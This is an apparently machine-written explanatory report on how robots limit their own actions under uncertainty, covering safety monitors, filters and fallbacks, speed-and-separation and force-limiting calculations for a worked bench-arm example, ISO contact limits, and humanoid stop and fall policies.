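# Robots that limit their own actions under uncertainty: damping, stabilising and stopping

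## What it means for a robot to limit its own actions

A robot limits its own actions when part of its control system withholds, changes or replaces commands the robot would otherwise follow to do its task. For example, an industrial arm slows down as a worker approaches, or a drone lands when its camera is failing. Engineers build in this behaviour because a robot's sensors, models and motors are imperfect, and their errors can bring it into physical contact with people and objects. The methods come from control theory, machine safety and, more recently, machine learning, which often use different terms for similar parts.

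### The control loop

Nearly every robot runs a loop that repeats many times a second. Sensors measure the robot's body and its surroundings. Software combines the measurements into a state estimate, a best guess at where everything is and how fast it is moving. A controller computes a command from that estimate and the task, and motors turn the command into force. The motion changes the world, and the sensors measure again. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, organises the whole subject around this feedback because each action alters the observations available for the next one.

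One example in this report is a robot arm that moves parts across a bench while a person works beside it. Its effective moving mass, roughly the mass a person would feel on impact, is 5 kg. It works at 1.0 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and starts braking 0.1 s after an event such as the person leaning in. These values stay the same whenever the bench arm reappears.

The delay is easy to overlook because no single component causes it. Gao and colleagues break it down into sensing, preprocessing, inference, queueing, communication and actuation, and note that rare long delays matter even when the average is short. For the bench arm, 0.1 s represents the total delay, during which the arm keeps following a command computed for conditions that have since changed.

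The state estimate also contains errors. Encoders in the joints measure the arm's position directly, but the person is much harder to locate. If a hand disappears behind a box, the software has to estimate where it is from its last known position and a model of how hands move. A Kalman filter, a standard method for this, predicts the state, corrects the prediction when a new measurement arrives, and computes how uncertain the estimate is. That uncertainty generally grows while the hand stays hidden, and its accuracy depends on the motion model.

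Most modern robots run several control loops at different speeds. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that learned controllers typically run more slowly than the motor controllers beneath them. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a project in which real arms improve their own skills, the learned part produces targets at 30 Hz and the joint controllers follow them at 100 Hz. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the robot company Figure reports faster rates for its humanoid, with one network setting joint targets at 200 Hz and another handling balance and contact at 1 kHz. The fast loop therefore usually responds to a sudden contact first, and the slower loop, which holds most of the information about the task, responds later.

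### One action, four components

The nominal controller pursues the robot's task. It may be a hand-written program or a learned policy, which is a mapping from sensor readings to actions fitted to training data. Three other components surround it. A monitor checks whether the robot is still inside its bounds, the range of states, forces and conditions in which its designers intended it to operate normally. A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes any that would break a constraint. A fallback is the behaviour that takes over once the nominal controller is no longer allowed to control the robot.

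The system in *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) is simple enough to trace a single action from start to finish. A robot arm learns by trial and error to plug a USB connector into a slot without touching protected areas of the motherboard or pressing too hard. Two cameras and the arm's sensors provide images, position, velocity, gripper state and contact forces ten times a second. The task policy, which is the nominal controller, uses these to propose a target pose for the gripper.

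Before the arm moves, a second network called the critic acts as the monitor, processing the observations together with the proposed action. It returns the estimated risk that the action leads to a violation, now or later, and an uncertainty score that rises when little training data supports that estimate. A gate, acting as the safety filter, then compares these numbers with thresholds of 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty, which Shithil and Liu set in advance from 50 successful and 50 failed runs. If both numbers are below their thresholds, the gate sends the proposed pose to the arm. Otherwise, it discards the proposal, and a recovery policy supplies the action as the fallback. The recovery policy learned from 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm away from near-failures, and it keeps control until the task policy's proposals pass both tests again.

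Over three-hour training sessions, three per method, the arm averaged 15 unsafe events when the gate used both risk and uncertainty, 32 when it used risk alone, and 56 under a standard learning method with no gate. Using uncertainty as well as risk therefore roughly halved the number of unsafe events. But 15 is still well above zero, and Shithil and Liu offer no formal guarantee, because the critic and the fallback both learned from limited data.

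Other work draws these distinctions differently. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, treat the monitor and the fallback as parts of the filter. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reserves "safety filter" for something that alters an action as little as possible, and uses "runtime assurance" for a monitor that switches to a trusted backup. SEVI falls between the two, since it checks every action but replaces a rejected one outright. Keeping the four names separate is still useful because the parts fail in different ways. A monitor can miss a fault that the fallback would have handled, and even a perfect monitor is little use if the fallback cannot bring the robot to safety in time.

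The main reason to wrap a learned controller in this way is to make safety easier to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes an established version called Simplex, in which a learned controller acts for as long as a monitor allows it, with a verified safe controller as backup. The backup only has to keep the system safe, not match the learned controller's abilities, so engineers can make it simple enough to analyse.

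A second attraction is what *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls separation. If the safety argument rests on the gate, developers can retrain or replace the learned part without repeating the argument. The same paper argues that a widely used way of certifying such gates violates the conditions for separation. A more ordinary problem is shared equipment. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a filter fed by the planner's corrupted camera stream can fail along with the planner. SEVI seems vulnerable to this because its critic and task policy both depend on front and wrist cameras, so a smeared lens could mislead both.

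### Damping, stabilising and limiting

A robot can restrain its own motion in several ways. Damping removes energy from the motion. A damped joint produces a torque against its own movement, and the torque grows with speed, so a swinging arm settles instead of oscillating. Passivity, the property that a system never gives out more energy than it has stored or received, formalises this idea. Stabilising returns the robot to a balanced or steady state after a disturbance. For example, an arm returns to its path after a knock, and a humanoid steps forward after a push. Limiting restricts which commands reach the motors. *ENPIRE*'s gripper, for instance, applies a grip force capped by a torque limit instead of closing to a fixed width.

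These responses are not interchangeable. Damping only resists movement, so it does not stop a motionless arm from pressing on somebody's chest. Preventing that requires a limit on force. A limit on commands takes no energy out of an arm that is already moving, so the bench arm also needs brakes.

Stabilising can require more energy. A humanoid that stumbles has to step quickly to recover, and a tight cap on leg torque could make it fall. Gao and colleagues warn that even stopping, the most obvious restraint, may make a legged robot fall over if it freezes in mid-stride.

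Stability and safety are also distinct properties. Hsu and colleagues point out that in general neither is sufficient for the other. If the bench arm reliably returned to a pose where the person now stands, it would be stable but dangerous.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and unfamiliar conditions

Limiting its actions slows a robot down, so designers want it to limit them more when its estimates are less reliable. The reason an estimate is unreliable then matters.

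Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or chance, and more data would not reduce it. *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (2026), a paper on robots that map their surroundings while locating themselves, gives the example of thermal noise in a motion sensor. Each new reading contains new random noise, no matter how many readings came before it.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge or data, and more data can reduce it. Shithil and Liu tested this on their USB task. They collected 200 trajectories from one region where insertions tend to fail, trained versions of the critic on 10, 50 and 100 percent of them, and evaluated each version on the same 50 held-out trajectories. Epistemic uncertainty fell as the share of training data rose.

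Separating the two is useful in practice because they call for different remedies. *TRIAGE* (2026), a method for robot arms, responds to suspected sensor corruption by trying to recover the observation, and to a change in how the robot moves by adapting the control. It uses "aleatoric" a little loosely, for any observation outside the normal range. That would include the effect of a fogged lens, which is not irreducible noise.

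A third term, out-of-distribution (OOD), better describes a fogged lens. It refers to conditions unlike the data used to train or calibrate a model. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) give the example of a delivery drone whose vision model was trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. They also acknowledge that the field has no agreed precise definition of the term.

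OOD conditions often come with epistemic uncertainty, but the two terms have different meanings. Sinha and colleagues note that a model can also do badly on a rare input from its training distribution, because the finite training set contained too few similar examples.

Unfamiliar conditions can weaken the monitor as well as the controller. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and changed the cable layout, their critic detected 57 percent of unsafe runs, down from 82 percent.

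### From fences to learned policies

Early industrial robots had little need to limit their own actions, at least in theory, because a barrier kept people away from them. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes two accidents in which people came into contact with robots anyway. In 1979 a transfer vehicle's arm killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan while he was fetching parts by hand. In 1981 a robot in Japan crushed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker, after he climbed over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it.

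The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated a death in 1984 and recorded it in more detail in its *Fatal Accident Summary Report*. A hydraulic robot pulled castings from a machine, dipped them in a tank and passed them to a press, in 27 programmed steps that took about a minute. A die-cast operator got inside the safety rail, either over it or through one of two gaps, 32 and 19 inches wide. The robot pinned him against a steel pole, stalled, and kept pressing. He died five days later.

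The employer then installed a fence that closed the gaps, which was sensible but left the robot unchanged. The robot's control system had not reduced the force after the stall. Damping would have made no difference by then, because the robot had already stopped moving.

A fence suits a robot whose motions are known in advance. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, says in its technical manual that a robot's movements are predictable if the workpiece and the environment stay constant, but that a change to either can affect them. Manufacturers design collaborative robots to interact directly with workers, so person and machine are no longer separated. Robots that run learned policies have no fixed list of motions.

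Figure says that one neural network with 10 million parameters, trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for whole-body control of its humanoid. The robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. Engineers can search hand-written code for the conditions it handles, but a trained network has no such list, and a robot in a home can encounter conditions that its builders never wrote down.

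Small changes can cause failure. Gao and colleagues report a simulated test of a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. The version tested relied on a single external camera view. Changes to the camera cut its success rate on the same tasks from 95.3 to 16.8 percent.

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key safety standards in current research lags behind the technology. Designers therefore cannot count on listing every hazard beforehand, but they can still set limits on speeds, forces and distances that apply whatever the hazard, and try to detect when conditions have become unfamiliar.

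### Limits and goals

Such measures limit how a robot acts but do not determine its goals. Gao and colleagues give the example of an attack in which a robot may obey every force and speed limit and still carry a cup to a destination the attacker picked. Ordinary mistakes can also go undetected. A monitor that checks only for stale sensor data and failing hardware may not raise an alarm when a robot gently picks up the wrong cup.

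This is partly deliberate. Hsu and colleagues show that engineers can, in principle, design a safety filter without any knowledge of the task, so one filter can serve many tasks. But such a filter cannot distinguish a good task from a bad one. Catching a bad task requires separate checks on the instructions and plans that reach the robot. A speed limit on the bench arm makes a collision with the person less violent but does not affect whether the arm is moving the right parts.

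## Setting the bounds the robot must stay within

A limit on a robot's speed or force needs a number that someone can justify. Engineers usually start by listing the ways the robot could hurt someone. For each harm, they look for a measurable quantity behind it, set a bound on that quantity, and write down the conditions that must hold for the bound to protect people.

### From a harm to a number

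The list of harms depends on the job as much as on the robot. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) notes in the current edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots, that a small hot bolt can be a harmful load and a large box of tissues a harmless one. ISO has also dropped the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application, with its tools and workpieces, can be suitable for sharing a space with people.

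Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared this edition with the 2011 edition. The new edition lists 22 tasks for designers to consider, from commissioning to disposal, up from 10. The general method of risk assessment now comes from a separate standard, ISO 12100. But ISO concedes that it cannot list every significant hazard, so designers have to find some themselves.

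The next step is to find something the robot can measure. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Function Manual for Collaborative Robot* lists what one commercial arm can restrict: the position and orientation of its tool, speed, force, power and momentum. Hyundai limits momentum to reduce the impact of a collision, for example, and speed so that the operator can get away. For the bench arm, the result might look like this:

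| Harm | Quantity | Bound | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moving arm hits the person | Distance at a given speed | At least 0.68 m at 1.0 m/s | Walking pace, full braking, 0.1 s delay, a clear view of the person |
| The arm traps a hand against the bench | Contact force | At most 140 N | Blunt contact, a working force sensor |
| The gripper drops a 1 kg part | Grip force | At least 10 N | Correct weight, friction coefficient of 0.5 |
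| A hot part burns someone | Surface temperature | Taken from ISO 13732-1, on touching hot surfaces | Known material, brief contact |

The last column is easy to neglect. If oil on the part lowers the friction coefficient to 0.2, a two-fingered gripper needs about 25 N just to hold the part still.

### Stopping distance and the recoverable set

The 0.68 m in the table is the combined distance that the arm and a person travel before the arm stops. Suppose the person starts walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm is moving towards them at 1.0 m/s. The arm covers 0.1 m during the 0.1 s delay, then brakes at 5 m/s², which takes another 0.2 s and 1.0²/(2 × 5) = 0.1 m. The arm therefore travels 0.2 m in 0.3 s, while the person covers 0.48 m. The two need to be 0.68 m apart at the start, before any allowance for sensor error.

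At 0.25 m/s the arm stops within about 0.03 m and 0.15 s. In that time the person covers 0.24 m, for a total of about 0.27 m. ISO also sets 0.25 m/s as the ceiling for a robot's "reduced speed" function, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. At either speed, most of the distance comes from the person's movement, which the robot can't control. Slowing down helps partly because it gives the person less time to approach.

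Suppose the arm is moving at 1.0 m/s, the person is 0.5 m in front of it, and the constraint is that the moving arm must not touch the person. This state belongs to the safe set, which contains every state that satisfies the safety constraints now. But if the person steps forward, the arm cannot stop in time. Hsu and colleagues give the similar example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

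Designers therefore need a smaller set. The recoverable set contains the states in the safe set from which the robot can still stay safe, given its brakes, motors and delays. More formally, a state x is recoverable if there is some control policy that, starting from x, keeps the robot in the safe set at every later moment, for every disturbance the designers have allowed for. (Hsu and colleagues use different names: their "constraint set" is the safe set here, and their "maximal safe set" is the recoverable set.)

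For the bench arm, with distance d in metres and speed v in m/s, a moving state is recoverable when

d ≥ 0.1v + v²/10 + 1.6 × (0.1 + v/5).

The first two terms are the arm's travel and the last is the person's. Solving for speed gives a limit that the robot can recompute continuously:

v_max = √(2.81 + 10d) − 2.1.

When a person is 0.5 m away, the arm may move at up to 0.69 m/s. If the person is closer than 0.16 m, the arm must already have stopped, because someone walking covers that distance during the delay alone.

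The constraint applies only when the arm is moving. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ask what a robot could do to stay "safe" if somebody ran into it while it was still. There may be no good answer, and a designer has to decide whether such a collision counts as a failure before calculating anything.

### When an assumption fails

Each figure in the calculation can turn out to be wrong. The required distance at 1.0 m/s then changes:

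| Change | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.68 m |
| The person moves at 2.0 m/s | 0.80 m |
| The delay doubles to 0.2 s | 0.94 m |
| A heavy part halves the braking to 2.5 m/s² | 1.10 m |

If the arm is carrying the heavy part and the person is 0.7 m away, a monitor that compares only the distance with 0.68 m raises no alarm, although the arm could not stop in time. The monitor should therefore treat the excess payload as an out-of-bounds condition in its own right, whatever the distance. The arm would have to slow to about 0.6 m/s to make 0.68 m sufficient again. The same applies to a blocked view. If a stack of boxes hides everything beyond 0.5 m, the arm has to move no faster than 0.69 m/s, as though someone were standing just behind the boxes.

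Hsu and colleagues describe a safety guarantee as a statement of the conditions under which a system will avoid a particular kind of failure. Engineers of self-driving cars call these conditions the operational design domain. If the designers of a robot arm allowed only for people walking, the guarantee does not cover a person who runs at the arm.

Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. Hyundai tells users to check the position encoders, torque sensors and tool data before relying on the arm's safety functions. Hartmann and colleagues note that ISO now requires checksums for safety settings, which help to reveal altered values. Brake wear is harder to detect because it may only show up when the arm next brakes hard. A designer who can't monitor a condition during operation needs to test it periodically or assume a more pessimistic figure.

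Even the stopping time is uncertain for a legged robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid behind a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it. The humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and where it is in its stride, and it can also walk towards the curtain. The engineers restricted its route and speed and used the longest stopping time they had measured. They present the resulting distance as a bounded estimate and do not claim that it is certified. That seems right, because the robot could take longer to stop in conditions they did not test.

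### Speed and separation monitoring

Designers have two standard ways to limit what a robot arm can do near people. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the arm far enough away to stop before contact. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it can be.

The first method extends the bench-arm calculation. The arm must stop if the person comes closer than the protective separation distance:

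S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the reaction time, T_s is the stopping time and S_s is the distance covered while braking. C allows for a body part that gets past the sensor before detection, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives realistic allowances of 0.08 m for C and 0.02 m for each of the two position errors. Adding them to the bench arm's 0.68 m gives 0.80 m. The same experiment assumed a human speed of only 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. At 1.6 m/s, the human part of the distance would have risen from 0.18 m to 0.37 m, an increase of 0.19 m, compared with 0.12 m for all three allowances together.

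The usual speeds come from ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safeguards such as light curtains. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* lists the 2024 edition's values as 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for arms and hands. Designers may use the walking speed if the distance calculated at 2.0 m/s exceeds 0.5 m, but the final distance must be at least 0.5 m. This rule supports the 0.68 m figure for the bench arm, but not the 0.27 m figure at the lower speed, because a reaching hand raises that requirement to 0.33 m. ISO 10218-2:2025 still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855.

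The separation formula used to be in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016. Hartmann and colleagues report that it is now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025, a binding part of the standard. The 2025 edition became a harmonised standard under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, so these are the current rules in the EU.

Many installations use a simpler rule than the full formula. The cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) have a laser scanner with an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed when the warning field is clear, slows in proportion as someone approaches, and stops when they reach the protective field. On the bench arm, a straight ramp from zero at 0.16 m to full speed at 0.68 m would allow 0.65 m/s at 0.5 m. This is slightly below the 0.69 m/s limit, so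 the simplification sacrifices little speed.

A larger robot benefits more from a zone that changes shape. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes spheres around each link of an arm that grow as it speeds up and shrink as it slows. With these spheres, production took 11 percent longer than with no safety interventions, but less time than with a conventional method that varied speed by distance.

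Assumptions about human motion can also waste time. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, argue that treating a person's speed as constant causes unnecessary stops. They use measured human acceleration to predict the smallest separation during a worst-case stop, and restrict the robot's motion accordingly. This probably reduces the wasted time, but the bound then also depends on the quality of the acceleration data.

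### Power and force limiting

If a person has to work within reach of the arm, keeping 0.8 m away may be impossible. The second method calculates a speed limit from the force a body part can tolerate.

Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation. They model the robot as a mass m_R hitting a body part of mass m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent soft tissue. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, that speed is m_R v/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy lost by then is ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H), and the spring stores it as F²/(2k). Setting F to the tolerable force gives

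v_max = F_max/√(μk).

Earlier derivations assumed a fully inelastic collision, in which the bodies don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary because the peak force occurs before any rebound.

The tolerable force depends on whether the person can move away. ISO distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps it against something. The limits for transient contact are generally twice as high, on the reasoning that tissue tolerates a brief load better.

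Suppose the bench arm, with an effective mass of 5 kg, hits a forearm, to which ISO assigns a mass of 2 kg. A stiffness of 40,000 N/m is reasonable for illustration. With a transient limit of 320 N, the arm may move at up to 1.34 m/s. If the arm traps the forearm against the bench, the forearm can't recoil and μ rises to the arm's full 5 kg. The quasi-static limit of 160 N then applies, and the maximum speed falls to 0.36 m/s. The arm's normal speed of 1.0 m/s would therefore be acceptable in open space but nearly three times the limit near the bench surface.

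A speed limit reduces only the initial impact. To prevent a death like the one NIOSH investigated in 1984, the controller also has to cap the force the robot keeps applying after contact.

The permitted speed also depends on the tool's shape. Where pressure sets the limit, the tolerable force is the maximum pressure times the contact area, so Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the permitted speed. A narrower tool must move more slowly. ISO's shortcut estimates effective mass as half the robot's moving mass plus the payload. Zanella and colleagues warn that this is often too cautious, but in some poses it underestimates the mass and allows too high a speed.

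*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that both methods produce a maximum speed. A designer can therefore combine them. For example, the bench arm could run at 1.0 m/s while the person is more than 0.8 m away and slow to 0.36 m/s when they come closer.

### Where the contact limits come from

The evidence behind the contact limits is uneven. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure became painful. According to Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, that study supplied the pressure limits for clamping. The limits for blunt contact and impacts came from a literature survey, and Behrens and colleagues call them preliminary.

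ISO said in ISO/TS 15066 that it expected the values to change, but Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 standard adopted them unchanged in Annex M. That annex is informative, so the values are not formally binding, unlike the separation formula.

Later measurements suggest that many of the force limits are too high to prevent pain. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 men in their twenties with slow, sustained contact. Behrens and colleagues tested 112 men and women, using a slow probe to simulate clamping and a pendulum to simulate impacts, and proposed replacement limits.

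| Body point | ISO limit, clamping | Pain onset, Han and colleagues | Proposed limit, clamping, Behrens and colleagues | Proposed limit, impact, Behrens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 65 N | 36 N | 40 N | 70 N |
| Breastbone | 140 N | 50 N | 80 N | 110 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 37 N | 60 N | 90 N |
| Forearm muscle | 160 N | 45 N | 100 N | 170 N |
| Back of the dominant hand | 140 N | 87 N | 150 N | 250 N |
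| Thigh | 220 N | 87 N | 140 N | 200 N |

The proposed impact limit of 170 N for the forearm lowers the bench arm's maximum speed in open space from 1.34 to 0.71 m/s, so its normal speed of 1.0 m/s is too fast. Where clamping is possible, the proposed limit lowers the maximum from 0.36 to 0.22 m/s.

Even the lower limits would not prevent all pain. Behrens and colleagues set them at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds, so about three quarters of people would feel slight pain at the limit. But they cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the pain limits. Han and colleagues suggest using the maximum bearable pain as the criterion, because volunteers who reached it rarely had more than minor skin reactions and robots could then work faster. Biomechanical evidence can only partly settle whether workers should accept more pain in exchange for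 faster robots.

The lower figures seem better for frequent or unexpected contact, at least until ISO revises the annex. Neither study tested children or frail people. ISO 10218-2 excludes household robots and places open to the public, so a company building a home robot can't simply adopt its limits.

### Harms without a simple variable

Some harms depend on more than one quantity. If the bench arm hands the person a mug of hot coffee, the risk of a scald depends on the coffee's temperature, how full the mug is, how the arm moves and where the person's hands are. ISO 10218-2 is little help here because it does not cover the hazards of handling loads that are themselves dangerous, such as molten metal or acid.

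One approach is to limit quantities that stand in for the harm, such as tilt and acceleration. When the arm brakes at 5 m/s², the surface of the coffee tilts by about 27 degrees. In a mug 8 cm across, the coffee rises about 2 cm on one side, and sloshing can raise it further. An emergency stop that prevents a collision could therefore spill coffee on the person.

Limiting braking to 1 m/s² reduces the rise to about 0.4 cm, but the arm then needs 0.6 m and 1.1 s to stop from 1.0 m/s, and the required separation grows from 0.68 to 2.36 m. Moving at 0.25 m/s with the same gentle braking reduces the separation to 0.62 m. One set of bounds has to address both harms, and in this case only a slower arm can do that at a practical distance. Fitting a lid or filling the mug halfway would make this considerably easier.

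Stand-in quantities don't work well when nobody can say in advance which motions cause the harm, as with a torn bag or a tangled cable. Hsu and colleagues define failure as a set of states that the robot must never enter. This set doesn't have to be defined by a formula in one variable, so a designer can train a model on examples of failures and successes to estimate where it begins. Shithil and Liu's critic for the USB task does roughly this.

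A learned boundary depends on the examples used to train it, and that critic became less reliable when the scene changed. In the coffee example, a sensible design would keep firm limits on tilt, speed and acceleration and use a learned estimate only to tighten them. The conditions to monitor would then include similarity to the training examples, along with payload, friction and delay.

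## Choosing the fallback and when to switch to it

Designers also have to decide what the robot does when it leaves its bounds and how early it must switch to that fallback. Most machines stop, but stopping is safe only if the robot can hold itself up afterwards and has stopped in a good place.

### Safe states for different bodies

The bench arm is an easy case because industrial arms usually have spring-loaded brakes that close when the power goes off and can hold the arm in position without a working computer.

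Even so, holding still can be the wrong choice. If the arm has trapped the person's hand against the bench, closed brakes keep the hand there, so the arm should back off a few centimetres instead. A gripper that opens when it loses power will drop its part. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns factory engineers that stopping midway through an action can create new risks, and recommends that they define approved exit states, then withdraw the robot's authorisation at random points and compare its response with the plan. For the bench arm, that means interrupting it while it reaches, grips, lifts and releases, because the right exit may differ at each stage.

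A standing biped falls if its motors lose power, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes the robot's safe state as an actively controlled one. That state lasts only as long as the balance controller and the battery keep working, whereas a braked arm can hold its position without either.

A multirotor drone also needs power to stay where it is, and it has further to fall. If its motors stop at a height of 30 m, it hits the ground about 2.5 s later at roughly 24 m/s, ignoring air resistance. Landing from that height at 1 m/s takes 30 s. A battery monitor therefore has to trigger the landing while the drone still has more than enough charge to reach clear ground and descend for 30 s. Hovering can be a temporary fallback while a camera recovers, but it uses charge needed for landing.

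Like the arm, a car can stand still without power, but the traffic around it can make stopping dangerous. Braking gently at 3 m/s² from 25 m/s takes about 8 s and 104 m, and leaves the car stationary in a lane where others are driving fast. Pulling over avoids that, but requires the car to keep steering and sensing its surroundings for longer. Engineers of self-driving cars call the target a minimal risk condition, a term that allows for the possibility that no available state is free of risk.

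| Body | If the power goes off | Usual safe state | What the fallback still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Brakes close and it holds | Standing still | Brakes, and nobody trapped |
| Biped | It falls | Balanced standing, then sitting | Balance control, motors, battery |
| Multirotor drone | It falls | Landed on clear ground | Lift, height estimate, charge |
| Car in traffic | It rolls or stops where it is | Stopped out of traffic | Steering, brakes, a view of the surroundings |

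The last column matters most when a part has failed. A fallback won't work if it depends on the part that failed, so a designer may need several fallbacks, each requiring less than the one before. A drone with a failed camera can still land using its altimeter, though it can't choose the spot.

### Stop categories

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 classifies stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, leaving friction or mechanical brakes to stop the machine. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while they bring the machine to rest, then removes the power. A category 2 stop also uses the motors but leaves the power on afterwards.

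On the bench arm, category 0 is the simplest to build, though the arm may leave its planned path as it brakes. Category 1 lets the arm slow down along the path. Category 2 suits brief interruptions, such as the person reaching across for a tool, because the arm can resume quickly, but it relies on the controller to keep a powered arm still.

A walking humanoid falls if a category 0 stop cuts its power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* instead brings a Unitree G1 to a balanced standing halt and tentatively compares this to a category 1 stop. The comparison holds only if power is eventually cut with the robot in a stable position. If the robot keeps standing under power, category 2 seems the better description.

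The halt also takes much longer than the bench arm's 0.3 s. If the robot has one foot in the air when the command arrives, it generally has to place that foot before it can stand still. Sensing, computing and radio transmission together take up to about 0.12 s, and the mechanical stop takes 0.3 to 1.0 s. The worst-case total is about 1.1 s, in which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers nearly 1.8 m.

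The same project broke the link between the robot and its safety controller in four different ways, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s every time. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have about a 28 percent chance of passing all twelve trials.

In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, describes adding a safety controller outside the robot. This created a new hazard, because the robot fell if it lost communication with the controller. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop that also covers lost communication. The emergency stop keeps the actuators powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

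### Damped sinking and controlled falls

Once a humanoid can no longer stay upright, the fallback can only influence how it falls. The simplest option is a damped mode. A joint controller normally computes a torque

τ = K_p(q* − q) − K_d q̇,

where q is the joint angle, q* the target angle and q̇ the joint's speed. The K_p term pulls the joint towards its target and the K_d term resists movement. Damped mode sets K_p close to zero and keeps K_d, so the legs stop trying to hold a pose but still resist folding. The robot sinks, more slowly than it would with limp joints.

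Going fully limp seems to be a poor fallback. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways for a G1 to fall, and collapsing with zero motor torque produced the highest accelerations and joint forces.

A learned policy can do better than damping by controlling which parts hit the ground. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained one in simulation on falls provoked by pushes, slips, trips, sensor noise and delays. The training penalises contact forces, with a weight of 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for sturdier parts such as the torso and thighs. It also penalises overloaded joints. A separate network switches control to the policy when it detects an unavoidable fall.

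They compared the policy with three alternatives in more than 5,000 simulated falls:

| Behaviour during the fall | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Falls that hit the head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking controller keeps running | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Damped mode | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

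Meng and colleagues emphasise reductions of 68.3 percent in contact force and 78.4 percent in joint torque, relative to the first row. Damped mode is a fairer baseline because it is very easy to add. Compared with damped mode, the reductions are still large, at about 59 and 57 percent.

The tests on the real robot measured impulse (force added up over time) with motion capture. Peak impulse was 367.1 N·s in damped mode and 286.1 N·s with SafeFall, a 22 percent reduction. That is close to the 18 percent reduction in simulation, although the two measurements cover different lengths of time. It makes physical sense that SafeFall reduces impulse less than force, because a falling robot has to lose its momentum however it lands, and a good landing mostly spreads the loss over a longer time. The larger reductions in force were measured only in simulation.

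SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, but many of the worst falls happen on stairs and ledges. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) adds vision so that one policy can soften a fall and stand up again on varied terrain.

A more serious limitation for shared workplaces is that SafeFall's objective includes damage to the robot but not injury to people nearby. Protecting the robot may even increase the danger to a bystander. The policy in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned to spread the robot's legs to lower its centre of mass, which could also knock them into someone's ankles. Near people, a humanoid should probably lower itself before it is in danger of falling.

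### Digit 5

Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, announced on 15 September 2026, has a fallback of this kind. Agility says the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (press release quoted in Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*). The company's chief technology officer adds that the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

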